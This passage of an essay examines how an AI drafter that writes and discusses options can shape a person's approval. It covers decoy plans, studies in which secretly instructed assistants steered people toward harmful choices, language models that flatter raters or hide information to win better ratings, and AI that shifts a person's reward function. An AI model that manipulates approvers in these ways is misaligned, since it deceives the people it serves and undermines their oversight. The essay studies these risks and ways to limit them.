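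If decoys only sway people who are nearly indifferent, they do little harm to someone who knows both options well and likes them equally. But the manager is torn between A and B because she doesn't know how a closed day would affect her patients. She would be just as easy to sway even if one plan were much better for her clinic. If she spent an afternoon finding out how many appointments a closed day would cancel, a decoy would probably have less effect on her.

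Neither 2014 paper is about the compromise effect, or about seeing one plan alone, so the doubts don't carry over to those automatically.

### When it makes sense to learn from the options

Another way to defend the approver is to accept that the options influence her but deny that this is a mistake. Huber and colleagues mentioned an early version, in which people may assume that every option on a list is there because somebody buys it, and take that as a clue to what is good.

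The economist Emir Kamenica's *Contextual Inference in Markets* (2008) explains how customers can learn from what a shop stocks. Suppose some customers know exactly what suits them, and the shop stocks products for them. A customer who knows less can then use the range of products to judge what would suit her. If she thinks her needs are about average, the middle product is a sensible guess. The manager could reason the same way. She has no idea how long clinics close when they move, but if the plans on offer involve closing for anywhere from 1 to 10 days, and she thinks her clinic is fairly typical, something in between is likely to suit it.

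A similar defence applies to the decoy. Andrew Howes and colleagues argued in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (2016) that people can't calculate exactly what an option is worth, but can often easily see that one option beats another on some feature. Someone who combines her rough estimates with these easy comparisons as well as possible will show the attraction effect.

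A simplified calculation, which is not theirs, shows why. Suppose the values of plans follow a bell curve, and that A, B and C are three random draws from it. The manager can't estimate any plan's value or see how A compares with the other two, but she can see that B is better than C. The better of two random draws is, on average, 1/√π ≈ 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. Because B is better than C, she should expect B to be that far above average and A to be roughly average, so she should choose B.

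Now suppose the drafter wanted B approved, for reasons unrelated to the chooser's interests, and wrote C to be worse than B. The chooser would see the same thing. But C would have been worse than B however good B was, so she learns nothing about B from the comparison, and B's expected advantage is zero.

She usually won't know which kind of drafter she has. Let *q* be the chance, before she reads anything, that the drafter planted C. An honest drafter's C would fall below B half the time, and a planted one always does, so seeing an inferior C should make her more suspicious. The chance that the drafter is honest falls from 1 − *q* to (1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*), and B's expected advantage becomes

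0.56 × (1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*)

If she initially thought planting was as likely as not, the advantage is 0.19, a third of what it would be with a drafter she trusted completely. At *q* = 0.1 it is still 0.46. Learning from the options is therefore reasonable when the drafter is very probably honest, but quickly stops being reasonable as doubt grows.

Kamenica considered the same problem from the seller's side. Once customers use a shop's range as a guide to what to buy, the shop has a reason to stock an expensive product that few people will buy, because it makes the next most expensive one look moderate. Customers who know this should trust the range less. They at least have some idea of what the shop gains from each sale, whereas the manager may not know what her drafter gains, if anything.

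The defence can also fail when the drafter is honest. In the shop, the middle product is informative because the range reflects what other customers want. But the manager asked for plans that differed as much as possible, so the range reflected her own request. A one-day plan at $420,000 may be there only because she asked for variety, and no clinic may ever have chosen anything like it. In that case, B's position in the middle is not evidence of what clinics need. An AI drafter could also learn to include decoys without anyone intending it, if its developers trained it on which sets of plans people approved quickly.

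Asking where each plan came from can give her most of the benefit of learning from options with less of the risk. A record of what ten similar clinics did is evidence about what suits a clinic. She could cross out any plan the drafter wrote to fill out the page, since it offers no such evidence, and choose again from what is left.

### Assistants that argue for an option

The drafter discussed so far influences people only by choosing which options to show them. An AI drafter can also talk to them, and researchers have measured the effect.

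*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 233 people rated four options, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. Some people were deciding on a purchase, such as a fitness tracker, and others on how to handle a personal problem, such as a quarrel with a friend. The researchers designed one option to be best and three to be harmful in some way. One tracker, for example, was cheap to buy but needed a subscription that would eventually exceed the budget. There were three assistants: a neutral one that tried to help, one with secret instructions to steer people towards one of the harmful options, and one with the same instructions and a list of manipulation techniques.

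People switched to a harmful purchase in about 60% of cases with the secretly instructed assistants and roughly 30% with the neutral one (the paper gives both 28% and 36%). For personal problems, the figures were about 42% and 13%. A hidden aim was enough to produce the effect, and adding a list of techniques made little difference. Most people found the manipulative assistants helpful, and only 13% of those who discussed purchases with the one without the list mentioned any sign of an ulterior motive.

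The purchases were imaginary, the products had no brand names, and nobody lost any money, all of which probably made people easier to sway. A fair number of people also switched to a bad option with the neutral assistant, which wasn't trying to steer them. But each person had a written description of the imaginary shopper's needs and budget, and people still moved away from the option that fitted it best. This is worrying for anyone who relies on a specification, because a list of goals helps only if the approver checks the choice against it after the conversation.

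A much larger experiment seems to point the other way. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One chatbot secretly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them, which moved opinion by 21 points.

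Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't make people sit through an argument about politics. This is much less reassuring about approving plans, because the manager has to discuss the plans with the drafter in order to direct it. Her position is therefore closer to the single conversation than to the eight weeks. The comparison isn't exact, because people knew that the open conversation was meant to persuade them, while a drafter with a stake in plan B would present its case as advice. She may also have firmer views about her clinic than most people have about an economic policy, or no view at all on a question like what a closed day is worth.

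An AI system is also good at this kind of conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 7,000 people, in which AI systems persuaded people more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. The advantage seemed to come from producing a lot of information quickly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, experts who had practised against it could match it. The manager might therefore limit the case for each plan to half a page, and the case against it to the same length.

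People may also push back less against an AI than against a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others believed they were talking to a person, but an AI wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in persuading a machine. The manager has a better reason to argue than they did, because a drafter can rewrite the plan in response to her objection.

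*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies with 3,208 people, in which some participants first read a general notice about how chatbots can persuade, for example by emphasising one side of an issue. The chatbot persuaded these participants less. This is more encouraging than the result for defaults, which still influenced people who knew about them. An argument may be easier to resist than a default because it gives people something to disagree with.

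In all of these experiments, the assistant discussed a political question or options that the researchers had fixed in advance, but did not write the options. A drafter both writes the options and discusses them, and estimating the combined effect by adding the two separate effects would be guesswork. An organisation that approves hundreds of plans a year could run its own test by leaving a randomly chosen plan out of some sets and checking whether its managers then chose differently among the rest.

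Giving the choice to an AI judge would not avoid the problem. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that 17 AI models choosing between products responded to the order of the options and to labels such as "best seller", often several times as strongly as people did.

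## Whether approval has authority when the offer helped form the preference

The manager of the larger clinic would pick plan A ($200,000 and 10 days closed) if the only alternative were plan B ($300,000 and 4 days closed). But when the drafter adds plan C, which costs more than B and closes the clinic for longer, she approves B. She read all three plans carefully, and nobody lied to her.

If she preferred one of A and B all along, judging well meant approving that one, even if nobody can tell which it was. If she had no preference until she saw the plans, "judging well" has to mean something else. Philosophers and economists have proposed several standards, and whether she judged well depends on which one we use.

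### A true preference underneath

Many behavioural economists would ask what she would have chosen if nothing had distorted her judgement. In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein say that policy should make people better off "as judged by themselves". They count a decision as bad if the person would have decided differently with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Economists use the term "preference purification" for trying to work out what the person would have decided under those conditions.

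Purification is sometimes clearly right. In an example from the economist Douglas Bernheim, Norma picks a yellow box because she misremembers it as holding bananas. It holds pears, and she would have picked the red box, which holds apples, if she had looked inside both. If the manager had approved B because she misread its price as $200,000, her approval would deserve no more respect than Norma's choice.

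But plan C did not give the manager any false beliefs about A or B. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that an inconsistency like this doesn't show which choice was the mistake. They cite a 1990 experiment in which students who owned a coffee mug valued it at $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning the mug is a poor reason to value it at twice as much, but we still can't tell whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

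Infante and colleagues' main argument is a thought experiment about Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner is the same as Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it. He would still need a correct way to weigh health against enjoyment, and Infante and colleagues know of no argument that one must exist. If there isn't one, he feels Joe's pull towards the food at the front and breaks no rule of reasoning by following it. They conclude that purification assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each person, trapped in a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology does not support this assumption.

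Purification could still help the manager with the facts. Suppose she learns that six extra days of closure would cancel 400 appointments. Choosing B then means paying $250 to save each appointment, which is easier to think about than paying $100,000 to save six days. But she still has to decide whether an appointment is worth $250, and she might not be able to work that out even with unlimited intelligence.

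*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification without the inner agent. It appeals to structural rationality, which requires a person's attitudes to fit together, rather than to a hidden process of perfect reasoning. This avoids the psychological objection, but the manager could make her attitudes fit together by always preferring A or by always preferring B, so coherence alone doesn't determine which she should prefer.

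Infante and colleagues would accept a more modest practice, which they call regularisation. A doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. The doctor can adjust those answers to fit a consistent model, because the decision requires one, without claiming to have found what the patient really wanted. An AI drafter does something similar when it infers from the manager's past choices what a closed day is worth to her. That estimate may help the AI draft better plans, but it isn't a good reason to overrule her.

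### Endorsement on reflection

The philosopher Johanna Thoma suggests a standard that doesn't require the preference to exist already. Sugden's *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* quotes her describing it as the preference a person would reach through "an ideal, well-informed reasoning process" that starts from the person's current interests and leaves the fundamental ones unchanged.

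A colleague could apply this test to the manager by telling her how plan C may have affected her, removing that plan, giving her the number of cancelled appointments and asking her to choose again. If she went back to A, her approval of B would fail the test. If she stayed with B and could defend it without mentioning C, there would be much more reason to respect her choice.

Sugden replies that people's sense of what matters to them changes with passing cues just as their choices do. In his words, "context-dependence goes all the way down". The manager might care more about closed days if she reflects after a patient phones than after her accountant does, even though she would be equally well informed both times.

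So people can withdraw some approvals after reflection, but reflection won't always leave them with a single plan. If she could endorse either A or B after careful thought, plan C influenced which one she chose. That is less serious than tricking her into a plan she would reject, though it still matters if the drafter earns more from B.

### Stability across option sets and over time

Bernheim and his fellow economist Antonio Rangel start from a person's actual choices and set aside any made without a proper understanding of the options. If the remaining choices always rank one option above another, they accept that ranking. If the ranking changes with circumstances that shouldn't matter, they accept that the answer is ambiguous.

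If the presence of C counts as such a circumstance, this method ranks B above C but does not rank A against B. Sugden called the approach "rather unhelpful" in his book, but later conceded that this was unfair. The method is useful here because it identifies the part of the approval that depended on the other options the drafter offered.

Checking whether a preference lasts has a similar limit. In a 1998 study by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to choose an unhealthy one, such as a Mars bar, when choosing in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. This was true whatever time the snack would arrive. Asking them twice would reveal that their preferences changed, but not whether to trust the choice they made when hungry.

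A preference can also be stable but arbitrary, like the prices in the noise auctions, which settled at a different level in each group. And people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. Suppose plan C had come with a letter from another clinic that closed for ten days and permanently lost a fifth of its patients. The manager might well switch from A to B after reading it, having learned something relevant to both plans. Her preference would still fail a simple test of stability, so anyone using such a test also needs to ask what she learned from the extra plan.

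### Satisfaction with the result

Even if she is happy with the move afterwards, that may not give her approval authority. *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018) quotes an example of Sunstein's in which Mary's employer automatically enrols her in a Bronze health plan, which is cheap but covers less, and she has no wish to switch. Had the default been the more expensive Gold plan, she would have been happy with that instead. Her satisfaction can't show which default was better for her, because she would have been satisfied with either.

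The manager could easily be in the same position. Once the clinic has moved, she will know how a four-day closure went, but not how she would have felt about a ten-day closure and an extra $100,000. She may also like B more simply because she chose it. Kanwal and Tran report that this happens most often when the initial preference was weak, and hers was weak enough for an inferior plan to change it.

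The social theorist Jon Elster raised a broader problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster asked why satisfying people's wants should be the measure of a good society if people stop wanting what they can't have. He called wants that adjust in this way adaptive preferences. They form without the person noticing, unlike the deliberate effort to want less that the Stoics recommended or a change of mind through experience.

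One of Elster's conditions is that the person could have done otherwise, because necessity can't have made her want something she was free not to have. The manager was free to choose A, so her approval of B is not a case of sour grapes. Elster's worry applies better to options she is never offered, such as the level front door she was tempted to drop from her list when every plan had only a ramp at the back.

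Elster also suggests a way to distinguish adaptation from learning. An adapted want tends to reverse when the missing option becomes available, whereas what someone has learned from experience tends to last. The manager could ask for one plan with a level front door, even an expensive one, and see whether she starts to care about it again.

### The freedom to choose

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces much of this disagreement to a choice between two principles. The first is that what is good for a person doesn't depend on the context in which she chooses. The second, consumer sovereignty, gives authority to her own choices. The manager's choices conflict with the first principle because she would choose A from two plans but B from three. Anyone who keeps that principle has to discount at least one of her choices.

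Sugden gives priority to her freedom to choose. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argues that people have an interest in having more opportunities, whatever they turn out to want and even if their wants are inconsistent. He later compared this with choosing a pension at 30. You can tell that a larger pension is better for you without knowing whether at 70 you'll want to take a world cruise or leave the money to rehome stray dogs.

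By this standard, the manager's approval of B stands. She could still have chosen A after C was added, and she doesn't owe anyone consistent preferences. But a drafter who found a better site and didn't mention it would have reduced what she could choose, even if she approved one of the remaining plans with complete confidence.

*The limits of opportunity-only* (2021) objects that Sugden's standard largely neglects personal agency. Drawing on the economist James Buchanan, it stresses the abilities people need to choose among options, especially when those options affect how their preferences form. A longer list could leave the manager with less control over her decision if the drafter picked the extra plans to steer her.

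The clinic case also differs from the pension case because the manager is deciding largely on behalf of patients, who will have to wait or travel as a result. Her freedom to choose is not an adequate answer to a patient who asks why the clinic needs to close for ten days.

### Written goals are constructed too

People also construct preferences when they write down goals, so what a manager wrote before seeing any plans isn't necessarily a safer guide than her later approval. For example, a form that opens with "maximum budget" can make her think about money first.

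This gives a symmetry argument:

1. If a preference loses authority merely because a person constructed it in response to how someone put the matter to her, this must apply to written goals as well as approvals.
2. People construct many of their written goals in response to the questions that elicit them.
3. So the fact that people construct preferences is not, on its own, a reason to favour either method.

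A better way to decide which to trust is to ask who controlled the conditions in which each preference formed, and whether that party gains from the answer. Suppose a removal firm that earns more from short, intensive moves writes the questionnaire about the manager's goals, and a colleague with no stake in the move later shows her three plans. Her approval of a plan deserves more trust than her written goals, even though the goals came first. If the colleague had asked about her goals and the firm had drafted the plans, the written goals would deserve more trust.

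Someone with nothing to gain can still influence her by accident. But there is no particular reason to expect accidental influences to favour one kind of plan, so they may partly cancel out across hundreds of decisions. A firm that profits from short closures will tend to push every decision the same way. An AI drafter with no commercial interest can have a similar effect if its developers trained it to win approval.

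The main reply to the symmetry argument is that a specification at least exists before the drafter acts. This is true if the manager writes it herself, without a form or an interview, and it is an advantage because she can compare the specification with what she later approves.

But her list may have been influenced too, even though it came first. She may have read a removal firm's brochure the week before. Adaptive preferences also affect specifications. If she has worked only in windowless rooms, she may have stopped hoping for daylight and not ask for it until she sees a plan for a sunny building. AI researchers have begun to study formally whether an early specification should bind someone later.

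### When an AI system can change its judge

AI researchers often represent what a person wants as a reward function, as in the backflip experiment, and usually assume that it stays the same. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse what happens when the reward function can change and the AI's actions can influence it.

In one of their examples, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first Bob hates the idea and scores each showing at −100. A single showing turns him into a believer, and as a believer he scores each one at +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, three showings in a row produce these totals:

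| Whose judgement counts | First showing | Second showing | Third showing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |

An AI that maximises the total score leaves Bob alone only if it uses his original judgement. If it uses his judgement at each step, *n* showings give a total of −100 + 100(*n* − 1), which is positive when there are more than two, so the AI influences him. If it uses his final judgement, even one showing gives a positive total, because by then he approves of it.

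Using Bob's final judgement closely resembles ex post approval, which Carroll and colleagues say gives the AI "carte blanche" to influence people. They think the standard way of training language models on human feedback works similarly, because people rate responses after reading them. The model can then earn a better rating by flattering people or hiding information.

Using Bob's original judgement is more like holding the manager to her dated specification. It protects Bob if he starts as a sceptic. But if he is a believer when the AI first learns what he wants, the AI has a reason to keep him believing, and to win him back if he begins to doubt. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in.

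Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows that original preferences can also make someone miserable. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet. An AI assistant encourages him until he becomes one, but he hates it. Because only his original ambition counts, the assistant keeps encouraging him. So the fact that a specification came first doesn't settle whether it should override what the person wants later.

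The paper compares eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts, and finds that each either risks undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious. The most cautious rule allows the AI to act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. It then excludes any action if another would be better for one version and no worse for the others. In Bob's case, the AI can only do nothing.

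The rule would give a different result for the clinic because its lease is ending. If doing nothing means having no clinic, the manager would presumably prefer both A and B to doing nothing, however much she values a closed day. The rule would also exclude C, which is worse than B on any valuation. But it would still allow both A and B, so it wouldn't settle whether her approval of B should stand.

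Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers can describe a case where the influence seems good. Suppose −100 is a child's score for a first piano lesson, and +100 is the score for each later lesson, once the child loves playing. Few people would object to the teacher's influence. Since we can't tell education from manipulation by the numbers alone, someone has to judge which changes are legitimate, and the paper doesn't provide a general test.

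### Judging the assistant and limiting its influence

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target for a general AI assistant. They think people build preferences from deeper values and reasons, much as in Fischhoff's philosophy of basic values. Asking what a person would want if she were better informed helps when she is missing facts. It helps less when her preferences have adapted to harsh or addictive surroundings, because the adapted preferences may be just as well informed as the earlier ones.

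They propose that an assistant should meet the standards of its role. When options are hard to compare, a good assistant doesn't pretend to know which is best, and helps the person make an informed choice. It also lets her values change without manipulating her. This suggests that her approval is valid if the drafter behaved properly in helping her reach it. If the drafter added C to get B approved, it didn't meet that standard. If it added C because she had asked to see every plan it considered, and it told her that B was better on both counts, her approval could be valid even though she saw the same three plans.

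This standard fits the symmetry argument well, because it applies equally to an assistant that asks about her goals. But the paper leaves open which changes in a person's values are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the people affected should negotiate and agree on the standards.

Kanwal and Tran would instead limit how an AI system changes people over the whole course of their dealings with it. Their framework separates what the system does, such as which plan it drafts, from how it presents information and asks questions. Within it, the system tries to improve the person's wellbeing, subject to five requirements:

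- **Inner coherence:** it should not set her immediate wants against her longer-term goals and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** looking back, she should not strongly prefer another course that was readily available.
- **Bounded influence:** it should not change her preferences too much or too quickly.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** when it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

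An approval would presumably count as valid if the dealings that led to it met all five. Reflective endorsement alone would not be enough, because it uses her preferences at the end, as the rule that favoured influencing Bob does. The limit on influence is meant to prevent that. At each step, it compares her expected preferences under the AI's policy with her expected preferences under some baseline policy. If the distance between them at time *t* is Δ(*t*), the system must satisfy both

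Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every step, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*

where δ limits sudden changes, *B* limits the total, and *T* is the last step.

Suppose managers who work with a human planner value avoiding a closed day at $12,000 on average, and similar managers who work with the AI drafter value it at $18,000. B costs about $16,700 for each day it saves, so the difference would be enough to change the choice. But Kanwal and Tran don't say how large a difference is too large, how to measure preferences, or which baseline to use. They acknowledge that comparing the AI with no intervention works badly if a person's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. For an AI tutor, they suggest that the baseline could be a human tutor. For the clinic, an experienced colleague and a removal firm's salesman are both human planners, but using the salesman as the baseline would allow the AI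 much more influence.
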